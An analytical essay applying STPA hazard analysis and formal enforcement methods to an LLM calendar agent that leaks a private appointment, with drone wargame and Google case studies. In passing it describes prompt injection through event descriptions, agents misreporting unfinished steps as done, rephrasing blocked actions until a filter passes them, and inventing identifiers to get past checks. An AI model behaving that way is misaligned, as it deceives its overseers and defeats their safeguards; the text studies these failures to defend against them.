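To be useful, a scenario has to trace an unsafe control action far enough back through its causes. Leveson and Thomas show a draft scenario in which an aircraft's computer doesn't brake because it receives no touchdown signal. They mark it as unfinished because it doesn't explain why the signal is missing. The finished version adds possible reasons, such as a wet runway that keeps the wheels from turning fast enough or a filter that delays the speed reading. "The agent takes the title to be harmless" is also unfinished, because it doesn't explain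 why the agent does so.

They also warn against listing single factors, which they call the most common mistake. A list with "sensor failure" and "delayed feedback" on it hides how factors combine, and the analysis turns back into FMEA. A finished scenario for the leaked appointment could be:

> The user accepts an emailed invitation from the clinic. The calendar stores it with the default visibility, so `list_events` returns it without a privacy mark. The developer has told the agent to explain changes politely, and the agent tells Bob that the appointment is the reason for the change.

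Each of these events is harmless in most weeks, and changing any one of them might have prevented the leak.

### Four classes of scenario

Some practitioners find this step ad hoc compared with the search for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds with a more formal procedure. He goes round the control loop and assumes, for one part at a time, that what goes in is right and what comes out is wrong. This gives four classes, shown here for a command that is unsafe when given:

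| Class | General form | Disclosure by the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller's input correctly shows the context, but the controller gives the command anyway | `list_events` returns the appointment with a privacy mark, and the agent mentions it to Bob |
| Unsafe feedback | The context is real, but the controller's input doesn't adequately show it | The appointment is private, but `list_events` returns nothing to indicate this |
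| Unsafe execution | The controller doesn't give the command, but the process receives it | The agent writes only to the clinic, and a tampered email tool adds an outside address |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The process doesn't receive the command, but acts as if it had | The agent writes only to the user, and the email service forwards the message to Bob under a holiday rule |

An analyst who thought only about the model would easily miss a cause like the holiday rule. The agent has good reason to mention the appointment to the user, and every component does what someone set it up to do.

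The forms change if the unsafe control action is a missing command. For a notice that never reaches Bob, unsafe execution means that the agent sends the email but the email service doesn't receive it. Thomas gives 16 forms, one for each combination of the four classes and the four types of unsafe control action. Each of the calendar agent's nine unsafe control actions has one high-level scenario per class, which makes 36. A reviewer can check that all 36 are there, but a free list of causes has no set number of entries to check against.

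Unsafe controller behaviour is harder to distinguish from unsafe feedback for a language model than for a spacecraft. A touchdown sensor either signals contact or it doesn't. But most adults would infer from a title such as "STD treatment appointment" that a calendar event is private, even if no field marks it as private. If the title counts as adequate feedback, the agent decided badly and the developer should check what the agent sends. Otherwise, the feedback was inadequate and the developer should add a privacy field. It seems best to write both scenarios, since the developer can apply both fixes.

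In Thomas's approach, the analyst looks for solutions to the high-level scenarios before investigating their causes in detail. An earlier set of slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), recommends refining a scenario only if the analyst has not found a solution. The simplest way to refine one is to ask the people who know the system why it might happen. In one real project, this took less than 15 minutes.

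For unsafe feedback, he also suggests assuming that the sensor works and reasoning backwards to what could make it send that feedback. On the Mars Polar Lander, a working sensor reported touchdown whenever the vibration exceeded a threshold. Specialists can then ask what could shake the legs that hard in the air, and the answers include the legs unfolding and the parachute opening. For the calendar, they can ask when a working calendar service would return a private event without a privacy mark, which is much easier to answer than why the agent might leak something. The user might have added the event from an app that lacks the setting, or accepted an invitation that the clinic left unmarked.

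Thomas reports that in every application, the procedure revealed critical scenarios that people had overlooked, including flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. He lists 14 applications since 2016, most of them MIT theses or talks at MIT's own workshop. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because people who examine a system a second time will often find something they missed, whatever method they use. He also concedes that the procedure takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

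### Causes inside a model-based controller

Unsafe feedback, execution and process behaviour mostly involve ordinary software, so an analyst can trace their causes in the usual way. The causes of unsafe controller behaviour are harder to trace when the controller is a language model, but an analyst can still collect known or plausible causes, for example from research on human error.

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) take the "dirty dozen", twelve established causes of human error, and look for a counterpart to each in agents based on generative models. The table below pairs each of five causes that matter for the calendar agent with the closest human cause on their list.

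| Cause | Instance in the calendar agent | Closest human cause |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete tool result | `list_events` returns only the first 50 events of the week, and the agent moves the meeting to an hour that only looks free | Lack of knowledge |
| Ambiguous goal | The user writes "sort out lunchtime tomorrow", and the agent moves the medical appointment instead of the meeting | Norms |
| Instructions hidden in data | The description of an invitation asks for a list of the day's other events, and the agent sends it | Distraction |
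| Pressure to finish the task | `update_event` fails twice, and the agent tells Bob that the meeting has moved | Pressure |
| Loss of earlier context | In the morning the user calls the appointment confidential, but the software later shortens the conversation and drops that sentence | Fatigue |

The incomplete tool result gives the agent a false process model. The agent has no evidence of a conflict at three o'clock and treats this as evidence that there is none. Assumptions about the environment as a whole can also be false. For example, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

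Norms are the closest match for an ambiguous goal because the model has to fill in what the goal leaves unspecified. Bellay and colleagues warn that norms a model absorbed in training may conflict with the policies it should follow. Polite people usually give a reason when they move a meeting, and an agent that has learned to write like them may do the same. A developer who asks only for "a friendly note to attendees" then unknowingly encourages the agent to leak the reason.

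The example given for pressure is an agent that has to carry out a five-step cyberattack, completes only the first and last steps, and reports all five as done. A tired employee might do this because a boss is waiting for the result, but the agent can do it just because the text it produces tends towards a successful ending. In the calendar example, the same tendency would lead the agent to give Bob a time that the calendar doesn't show.

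They also describe a cause that doesn't clearly match any of the twelve. An agent repeatedly reads its own output, so after rejecting an action that a policy forbids, it may rephrase essentially the same action until one version seems acceptable. If a filter stops a draft that mentions the clinic, the next draft may say "a health matter" instead and get through. A developer introduces this cause by letting the agent retry after every rejection.

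The comparison with humans is more useful for suggesting possible causes than for explaining them. The paper is a five-page proposal for future research and reports no measurements. Some of its pairings are loose. For example, it matches a lack of assertiveness with irrelevant output in one place and with losing track of scattered rules in another. Some of the weaknesses may also be rarer in newer models. But Bellay and colleagues distinguish between two approaches to error, and this distinction is useful regardless of the pairings. A person approach blames and retrains the individual, while a system approach also changes the surroundings so that inevitable errors do less harm. Retraining a model corresponds to the person approach. If the agent forgot that an appointment was confidential, the system approach would be to store this fact in the calendar instead of the conversation.

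### Controllers that act too late

The user and the developer also take unsafe control actions, such as failing to stop the agent when they should. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* examines the causes of such actions. It assumes a human controller, places the AI in the controlled process, and leaves automated AI controllers out of scope. Its factors therefore explain the decisions of the people who control the calendar agent, not the agent's own.

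Several of these factors apply to a user who has let the agent send emails without approval. The user may overestimate what the agent can do, or may not know that a model update has changed its behaviour. The user may also depend on the agent too much to switch it off. After months without a leak, the user may conclude that approval was unnecessary, even if they were only lucky.

If the AI acts faster than a person can react, the person has to predict what it will do, and according to the paper, such predictions are likely to be poor. Delays can occur in sensing, deciding or acting. In the paper's worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chats and flag bomb threats. If the agency learns that suspects have adopted new code words, the agent will keep missing them while its operators test the update and wait for approval.

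The effect of a delay is easy to estimate. If an agent makes *r* tool calls per minute, the number of calls it makes before an intervention takes effect is about

N = r × (t_sense + t_decide + t_act)

where the three times are the delays in noticing the problem, choosing a response and carrying it out. One finding in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* concerns a 30-minute monitoring delay, which may be too long given how fast coding agents act. At six calls per minute, an agent would make 180 calls in that time, even if someone then stopped it instantly. For the calendar agent, one email is enough for a leak. "The user switches the agent off" is therefore a safe command that can still fail to prevent the loss.

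### Adding an adversary

STPA-Sec extends STPA to security by treating an attacker as another source of loss scenarios. The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions can stay the same. Leveson and Thomas add only one consideration to the search for causes, which is how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose the feedback or the command.

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that this works because accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. For example, Bob's innocent suggestion in an event's description and an attacker's planted instruction can both lead the calendar agent to disclose the appointment. Keeping private details out of emails prevents the disclosure in both cases.

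The three work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and they tested the approach in a wargame. The system was a swarm of surveillance drones guarding a military base, with AI agents that let one person supervise all the drones. A defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. An attacking team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version to design attacks.

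Both teams listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. The defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The calendar agent's developer should note this, because an attacker won't follow the stakeholders' ranking. The employer may rank Dana's privacy last, but someone who wants to embarrass the company may target her private information first.

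The attackers proposed 21 attacks:

| Result | Number of attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the system | 20 | 95% |
| Not anticipated by the defenders | 11 | 52% |
| At least partially successful | 10 | 48% |

One successful attack exploited the fact that the drones automatically leave their route to investigate ambiguous signals. The attackers would create such signals to draw a drone away from the real intruders. This required no flaw in any AI model, and the defenders had no countermeasure. Other proposed attacks targeted the AI, for example by placing malicious instructions in the physical environment for the drone to read. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec directs attackers to the whole system, whereas red teaming of generative AI tends to focus on the model.

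They also conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The results support this only in part, since the defenders anticipated ten of the 21 attacks. No second team defended the same drones without STPA-Sec, so nobody knows whether that is a good result. At least some of the outcomes were also judged on paper. For example, one attack uses printed patterns to hide people from the drone's vision model, and its recorded outcome is that it needs testing. The result is still a useful warning against treating a list of scenarios as complete, because the defenders missed attacks despite using a systematic method, and the attackers needed only one gap.

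### Searching for causes or assuming the worst

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* acknowledges that no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding every path to a loss. An analysis probably misses the most paths inside a trained model, since nobody can read the model's decision rule from its weights. Bellay and colleagues add that small changes in input can produce large changes in behaviour, so an agent that is discreet about a "clinic visit" may not be discreet about a "check-up". Even if the table listed 50 causes instead of five, nobody would know how many were missing.

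One response is to keep searching for causes. Each cause the developer finds may have an easy fix, such as having `list_events` report when it has left events out. These fixes make unsafe commands rarer and often improve the agent's ordinary work too. But the search has no natural end, and the developer may have to start again when the provider releases a new model version.

Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the agent may take any available action in any context, and place the constraint outside the model. The analyst then accepts, without explaining it further, the high-level scenario in which the agent has the right information and sends the private details anyway. Whether the cause is politeness, a hidden instruction or a forgotten sentence, the agent makes the same call to `send_email`, so a check on that call could stop all three. Thomas's procedure already allows this, because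 the analyst looks for solutions before causes. One of his solutions for the lander is an interlock that prevents the engines from shutting off without an active landing signal, whatever the reason for the command.

This replaces an open-ended list of causes with a finite list of tools, but the developer still has to look for causes. Suppose the developer adds a check that blocks any email drawing on an event with a privacy mark. If the clinic's invitation arrived without a mark, the agent and the check both rely on the same bad feedback and the email goes out, so the developer still has to find out why marks go missing.

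A check on outgoing calls also can't catch calls that the agent fails to make. If the agent moves a meeting and never writes to Bob, there is no email to inspect. Some other program has to detect that an email is due and either send it or alert the user. And if the check can't tell a private draft from a harmless one, blocking both as a precaution would prevent a leak (H-1) but leave attendees with the wrong time (H-2).

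Assuming the worst therefore makes most sense for decisions inside the model, especially when the harm is irreversible, as it is once Bob has read the email. Searching for causes makes more sense for feedback, execution and process behaviour, because engineers can inspect these parts of the control loop and a hidden fault in them could also defeat the outside constraint. This leaves open whether outside constraints are enough for an unpredictable model.

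The developer can still use the known causes inside the model as tests. They can truncate a tool result, hide an instruction in an invitation, make `update_event` fail, and drop the user's request for confidentiality from the context. If private details still reach Bob's inbox in any of these tests, the constraint is in the wrong place or relies on missing information.

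## Turning constraints into requirements that software can enforce

A check outside the model needs a rule that a program can evaluate. SC-1a allows an outgoing message to contain only what its recipients may see, but a program can't work out from that rule whether Bob may see a particular sentence. Doshi and colleagues therefore first write a requirement, which states in ordinary language what the agent must or must not do, and then a specification, which restates the requirement precisely enough for software to check.

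Some rules in ordinary language are already almost precise enough for software to enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents. One forbids an airline's agent to help once the passenger has flown any part of the booking, which a program can look up. Another has the rule "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining "unsafe". Rules as precise as the airline's are rare. Of the 80 benchmarks, 61% state no rules for the agent, and another 24% state only general goals.

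For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues write two requirements and turn each into a specification:

| Subject | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Content of notification emails | Emails include only the essential details of the event (time, location, title, description). They leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. | The details of an event are private from anyone who does not attend it. Information derived from them is at least as private. Users may confirm privacy labels. No call to `send_email` may include data private from the recipient. |
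| Duty to notify | Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees. | One call to `send_email` for every attendee must directly follow each call to `update_event`. |

The first specification restricts where data may go, and the second restricts the order of tool calls.

### Rules about where data may go

Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along when a program copies or combines the data, and blocks any flow that the label forbids. The technique dates from the 1970s. It is typically used to reject programs that could pass unchecked input from a stranger to a database query.

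For the calendar agent, the label can be the set of people who may see the data. The first specification then becomes three rules:

readers(event) = the people who attend the event

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

send(*message*, *person*) is allowed only if *person* ∈ readers(*message*)

Under the second rule, a text that draws on two sources may go only to people who may see both. The user and the clinic attend the medical appointment, and the user and Bob attend the meeting, so an email that draws on both may go only to the user. If the agent addresses such an email to Bob, the software blocks it. An email that draws only on the meeting may go to Bob.

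The software can run this check without identifying the disease. The search for unsafe control actions didn't establish how the agent could tell whether a draft is private from Bob. Under the specification, the agent uses a list of attendees, which a program can look up. This rule also gives Dana some protection because, unless the user changes the label, the agent can't mention the meeting about her contract to colleagues who aren't attending.

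Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example that shows why labels have to travel with the data. A coding agent works with a confidential inventory and a harmless status report. It takes three steps:

1. It uploads the report to an outside site. The software allows this because the report is public.
2. It copies the inventory into the report. The software allows this too, but the report now carries the label "sensitive".
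3. It uploads the report again, and the software refuses.

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule that checks each command separately could allow the first and block the third.

A copy command has a visible source and destination, but an email may draw on anything in the model's context window. If the software treats the email as drawing on everything there, it will block nearly every notice to attendees. Doshi and colleagues mention two ways to avoid this. The software can give the email only the labels of the data that influenced it, which requires a reliable way to identify that data, or it can hide unrelated events from the model before the email is written. A developer could also have ordinary code compose the email by copying fields from the meeting. The label is then exact, because the code reads nothing else.

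### Rules about the order of calls

The second specification is a temporal rule, meaning a rule about sequences. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. It is the most common formal language in the field, according to Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. One of their examples forbids access to data whenever the agent has not authenticated itself:

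always (not authenticated ⇒ no access)

If Bob is the only other attendee, the duty to notify is just as simple:

always (update ⇒ next notice(Bob))

With several attendees, "directly followed by" becomes ambiguous. `send_email` takes one address, and only one call can come next, so the agent can't satisfy the literal rule for both Bob and a second colleague. There are at least two ways to repair it. For every attendee *a*:

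always (update ⇒ eventually notice(*a*))

always (update ⇒ next (notice until notice(*a*)))

The first version lets the agent do other things between the update and the emails, and it would accept an email sent a week later. Under the second, the agent may only send notices of this update until each attendee has one. Doshi and colleagues probably mean the second version, although it still permits two emails to the same person. Neither version sets a time limit, so neither fully captures "promptly". Even if the emails are the agent's next calls, they could go out an hour later if the agent is waiting for the user.

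A duty is also harder to enforce than a ban. A gate is a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and allows, blocks or replaces it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no such gate can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate can't undo a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it.

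The requirement that the agent eventually send the notices has the same form. Software could refuse all the agent's other calls until it sends them, but that wouldn't help if the agent stops working. The developer still needs a separate program that sends overdue notices or reverses the calendar change.

### Checking the translation

A specification can be precise and still differ from the requirement it came from. Suppose the user types "Moving this because of my clinic visit" into the description of the meeting with Bob. Bob attends the meeting, so its details are not private from him. An email to him that quotes the description therefore satisfies the flow rule, but it breaks the requirement, which excludes personal reasons unless the user explicitly authorises them.

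The user wrote the reason where Bob could read it, but many people treat a description as a note to themselves, so this is not the explicit authorisation that the requirement specifies. Part of the problem is that the requirement also lists the description among the essential details. The simplest remedy is to leave descriptions out of notices.

The problem is worse if the agent itself adds the reason to the event description with `update_event`, because the flow rule checks only calls to `send_email`. When the agent next reads the calendar, the reason looks like an ordinary detail of Bob's meeting unless the software has stored the original label with the text. SC-1a covers this leak because it applies to every outgoing message, whereas the requirement mentions only notification emails. The analyst should therefore compare the specification with both the requirement and the system-level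 constraint. Here the comparison leads to a second check that treats everyone who can read an event as a recipient of what the agent writes in it.

The notification rule differs from its requirement in three ways:

- The requirement covers "all other" attendees, but the specification covers every attendee, so the user also gets an email. This is only a nuisance.
- The specification applies to each call to `update_event`, even one that fails. The agent would then have to announce a time that the calendar doesn't show, which is hazard H-2. The rule should apply only once the calendar service has confirmed the change.
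- An update can change who attends. If the agent removes Bob from the meeting and the software then looks up the attendees, Bob never hears about it. The rule should cover everyone on the list before or after the change.

The two specifications also conflict when sending a draft and withholding it are both hazardous. One way to satisfy both is for the agent to prepare all the notices first and the software to check them. The agent would then move the meeting only if every attendee has a notice that passed. The notices would still go out only after the calendar service confirms the change.

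A developer might ask a language model to translate the constraints, but the evidence is discouraging. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A tool for temporal logic got 44.4% right by itself and 86.11% when it could ask the user about ambiguities. Neither test used safety rules for agents, and current models may do better than GPT-4o, which is now old.

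If the formula is wrong, a checker can pass unsafe behavior, and a more powerful checker won't fix that. Only people can tell whether a formula matches what they meant. One quick test is to write a dozen short sequences of calls, such as a failed update followed by two emails, ask the stakeholders which are acceptable, and compare their answers with the formula's results.

### Four tiers of enforcement

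Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers, according to what the software does when a rule applies:

| Tier | What the software does | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies the flow | Private data may not enter an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the flow | Each attendee gets an email after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits the flow without asking | The first notice to each attendee needs no approval |
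| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

One email can fall under several tiers. The allowlist entry determines only whether the first notice to Bob is necessary, and the notice's content still has to pass the other rules.

The developer adjusts the agent's freedom by moving flows between tiers. The strictest policy that Doshi and colleagues describe blocks `send_email` after any call to `list_events`. This prevents the leak, but it would also block nearly every notice that the mustlist requires, because the agent has to read the calendar to find conflicts. More permissive policies hide unrelated events from the model or allow emails that use an approved template. Another option is to ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company, but this would be a poor safeguard on its own because the original leak went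 to colleagues.

Asking the user about everything is less safe than it looks, because people who see the same question again and again stop reading it. Suppose the agent moves five meetings a day, each with six other attendees, and asks the user before emailing each attendee. The user answers 30 questions a day. If one draft in 600 contains something private, the user approves harmless emails for about 20 working days, on average, before seeing one that does, and by then clicking "yes" is a habit.

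Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that permission prompts also assume users understand what they are approving. In the original example, the user had agreed only to the new time, and a prompt such as "Allow an email to Bob?" would not have helped much. With labels, the software can instead ask, "This email to Bob draws on 'STD treatment appointment'. Send it?" Doshi and colleagues want the software to ask only when the decision could lead to an actual loss, which keeps the questions rare enough for people to read them.

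### Labels on tools and who vouches for them

These rules depend on labels, and somebody has to supply them. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's provider attach a few optional hints about what the tool does, but it advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose making structured labels compulsory, with at least three kinds:

- **Capabilities:** whether the tool can read, write or execute something.
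- **Data confidentiality:** whether the information is sensitive.
- **Trust level:** whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted.

`list_events` would be labeled as a read-only tool that returns confidential data. Its output would also be labeled untrusted if strangers can add invitations to the calendar. `send_email` would be labeled as able to write to the outside world. A general rule could then block confidential data from entering any tool with that label, including tools the developer adds later. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the software asks the user.

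The example labels are coarser than the specification they are meant to enforce. They mark an event's title as "public" or "private", but the flow rule depends on whom the title is private from. A "private" tag would stop the agent from emailing the clinic about the user's own appointment. To enforce the specification, the label would have to include the attendee list or point to it.

A company can probably trust the labels on tools it wrote itself. For other tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels, and they hope that software will eventually check some labels against the tool's code. A certifier would have to check more than a label's accuracy. For the fake Postmark package, a label that listed the ability to write to the outside world would have been accurate both before and after the publisher added the backdoor. Because the backdoor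 came in an update, a certificate would also have had to expire with each new version.

Adam and colleagues have built a prototype that analyses a tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. This would expose a tool that is described as only saving files but also sends usage statistics to its maker. Developers also wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which can, for example, limit writing to one folder. Remote attestation would confirm that the provider's server is running the analysed code.

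The test covered three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Code analysis alone blocked all the harmful versions but also one harmless one, while code analysis combined with sandboxes handled all six correctly. The test was small, and it used tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyze this way than Python or JavaScript. Learning that an email tool contacts the network would be of little use, since it has to do so to send email. The sandbox would have to control which addresses receive the message.

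Even a perfect check of the code can't show whether an event is sensitive. The provider of a calendar tool can confirm that `list_events` changes nothing, but only the user knows whether "Lunch with Sam" is a job interview. The specification partly avoids this problem by making every event private from anyone not attending, whatever its title.

### What the Alloy model shows

Doshi and colleagues tested their idea on a formal model instead of a working agent. They wrote the model in Alloy, a language for describing designs in logic. Alloy comes with a program that searches for situations that break a stated rule. The model contains the steps of an agent's run, the tools, and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. Safeguards, such as asking the user or formally releasing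 data, are steps that must occur at certain points.

The program quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email when there were no policies, but found none with the policies in place. It also confirmed that useful sequences remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it, and emailing the participants without a leak. This check matters because a policy that blocks everything would also prevent leaks.

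The search covers every sequence up to a set number of calls. If it finds no leak, the model has none within that limit, but a longer sequence may still leak. For example, the agent might read the calendar, copy the reason for the change into one event, copy it from there into another, read the calendar again, and then send an email. A search limited to four calls would miss this five-call sequence. The search is still worthwhile because many design errors show up in short sequences.

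Some methods can check action sequences of any length. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They can prove, for example, that a policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file, however many steps come in between. Both the Alloy and Lean results cover only the rules and labels, so if someone labels the medical appointment as public, the model and the proof remain correct even though Bob learns of the illness.

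### Other systems and where their rules come from

When Doshi and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, they had planned but not yet built the program that would intercept an agent's tool calls. The closest successor is a study by Hong and colleagues, which shares three authors with that paper and comes with published code. They examined the written policies of three benchmarks, for agents in customer service, cars and medicine, and found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the rules. Of those enforceable rules, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of the inputs to a tool call, and few needed information flow control or temporal logic.

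When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke software-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Software checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent gets clear feedback and tries again in a permitted way. The 74% is probably too high for agents in general, because Hong and colleagues chose benchmarks that already had checkable rules.

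Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, uses information flow control. It runs each of a coding agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what the command does, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. On two benchmarks, it blocked every attack within its scope, but also 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks that break no flow rule and actions in outside services that it can't observe.

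*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) treats the language model as the attacker and assumes that it knows all the rules. The system translates each proposed action into logic, and a solver checks it against a fixed set of axioms before the action runs. In two scenarios, money transfers and theft of company data, no attack succeeded and the system blocked nothing legitimate. The proof assumes that the agent can't bypass the check or alter the axioms. It also covers only what the axioms mention, so a calendar agent could still leak an appointment if no axiom covered appointments.

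These systems differ most in how they enforce rules, and much less in how they obtain them:

| Work | Method of enforcement | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | Four tiers and labels, in a formal model | A shortened STPA |
| Hong and colleagues | Checks in ordinary code | The benchmarks' written policies |
| Sistla and colleagues | Labels on files and network addresses | Rules and labels that people write |
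| Wu and colleagues | A logic solver | Axioms fixed in advance |
| Adam and colleagues | Code analysis and sandboxes | Assumed to exist; a person or a language model could write them |

Only the first row starts from what stakeholders could lose. The work in the other rows takes the rules as given, which is reasonable for research on enforcement, but its guarantees are only as good as those rules. Dantas and colleagues, who surveyed the wider literature, reach a similar view and call specification the bottleneck. Eight of their 38 studies focus on it, compared with 15 on verification. The survey is limited because one person selected the studies, and a later check found that 11 relevant ones were missing. It also classifies the work of Doshi and colleagues as runtime monitoring, although that work does not yet monitor anything.

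One study in the survey seems to contradict Hong and colleagues. In customer service tasks, software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the check. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax, and they rate the evidence for it as very weak because it comes from a single study. The study used two small open-weight models, which might have failed many of the tasks anyway, and stronger models may make better use of a refusal. Either way, developers should measure how many tasks agents complete safely and correctly, as well as how many calls the software blocks.

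The finding that simple checks are often enough favours a plainer design for the calendar agent. The developer could replace `update_event` and `send_email` with a single tool that takes only an event and a new time. Ordinary code would change the calendar, wait for confirmation, and send each attendee a fixed notice with the event's title, location and new time. The model couldn't add a reason to the notice or fail to send it, and the developer wouldn't need to track labels through the context window. The agent could no longer negotiate by email. It could also still move the wrong event, so the user would have to approve each move.

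## What applications of the method have found, and at what cost

A developer could have arrived at that single rescheduling tool without STPA, by asking what the agent needs to do. So the case for the method depends on what it finds that ordinary design work misses, and on how many hours that takes. Google has published fairly detailed accounts of both for ordinary software. Its site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, first used STPA in 2020, according to slides from a conference of the computing association USENIX (2025). Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) write in *STPA for Software Systems* that Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and a related method, CAST, to dozens of Google's internal systems.

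### An outage that waited for weeks

Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer tracks each service's usage and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article published by USENIX, describes a significant outage that one of these reductions caused in 2021.

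In STPA's terms, the rightsizer is a controller, and reducing a quota is its control action. The action is unsafe when the new quota is lower than what the service needs. The engineers looked for causes in each part of the control loop, much as Thomas does with his four classes of scenario. The possible cause that stood out was an underestimate of the service's usage, which the rightsizer got from a complicated calculation combining data from several collectors. Given an underestimate, the rightsizer would work exactly as designed and shrink the quota to match. Developers had focused heavily on the rule for adjusting quotas, but they understood this calculation less well.

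In the 2021 outage, the rightsizer received a figure for a critical service that was far too low. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in if it was wrong, but it never notified anyone that a reduction was pending. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* gives a slightly different account of what appears to be the same outage, in which the delay was 30 days and there were signs of the coming change, but no engineer was watching them. A developer could make the same mistake with the calendar agent by having it hold each change for an hour, in case the user objects, without telling the user.

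The analysis was presumably done after the outage, since the engineers write that they missed their chance to prevent it, but the article presents the analysis first, so it reads like a prediction. Someone who already knows that bad usage data caused an outage will quickly think of bad usage data. The example does show that STPA can cover this kind of cause, because its steps require the analyst to ask what happens if the feedback is wrong. We can't tell from it whether an analyst in 2020 would have come up with the right answer.

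For other systems, the engineers report finding hundreds of scenarios before any of them led to an outage. Each analysis took some "engineer-weeks". They dealt with some scenarios through quick fixes and others through planned engineering work. They don't estimate how many would have caused an outage, and it would be hard to find out, because once a flaw is fixed, no one can observe what it would have done.

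### Seven flaws in 27 hours

A smaller case is better evidence that STPA can find flaws in advance, because the developers had not yet built the system. Theo Klein, a Google Maps engineer, describes it in the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. The system was meant to keep road closures on the map up to date. It would read a file of all active closures, compare it with the previous version, and write any differences to the map's database. Everyone who looked at the design approved it.

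Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA on the program, and they found about three gaps. In the one he explains in detail, a new closure for a parade appears in version 2 of the file, but writing it to the database fails, and so do the retries. When version 3 arrives, the program compares it with version 2 and finds no difference, because the closure is in both. The closure never reaches the map, and Google sends drivers into the parade. The program's process model is wrong because it treats the previous file as a record of what is on the map.

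The developers asked for more sessions. In total, five engineers spent about 27 hours and found seven design flaws, or roughly one every four hours. The 27 hours include fixing the flaws, which took little effort because it only meant rewriting the design document.

The parade flaw carries over to the calendar agent almost unchanged. Suppose the developer's code decides who needs a notice by comparing the calendar with an earlier copy. If the email to Bob fails, the next comparison shows no change, and Bob never hears that his meeting has moved. The code should instead compare the calendar with a record of the notices actually sent.

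Anyone can follow the reasoning about the parade and see that the flaw is real. It is harder to say how much credit STPA deserves for finding it, because the STPA sessions also had an experienced facilitator and many more hours of attention than the ordinary review, which missed the flaw. Five engineers who spent 27 hours trying to break the design in some other way might have found it too. Klein, who calls himself a former "STPA hater", also had good reason to pick a case that went well.

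Klein says Google's engineers rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first fifth. In the road closure project, they analysed only about 20% of the control structure. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer who appears in the same episode, contrasts this with MIT's approach, which he considers suited to nuclear plants, where engineers have to solve every problem. Klein's group ranks scenarios without estimating probabilities, using the number of ways each could happen and, above all, the cost of preventing it.

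This seems reasonable for a first pass over a system that nobody has built. However, finding seven flaws in a fifth of the structure gives the developers no reason to think the other four fifths are safe. Ranking by cost also favours scenarios that are cheap to fix. For the calendar agent, it would put a missing retry ahead of leaks of private details in emails, which are worse but much harder to fix.

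Google's accounts repeatedly report that developers design commands carefully but give less thought to the feedback that controllers receive. Holthaus shows a four-box control structure from a real analysis at Google. As soon as the engineers had drawn it, they noticed that one controller received too little information for the decisions it had to make. Snover says that the most common problem they find is broken feedback, and the second most common is that nobody can answer when they ask what a system is for.

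### Four major incidents

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study in which two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that they could have corrected earlier. According to the paper, doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

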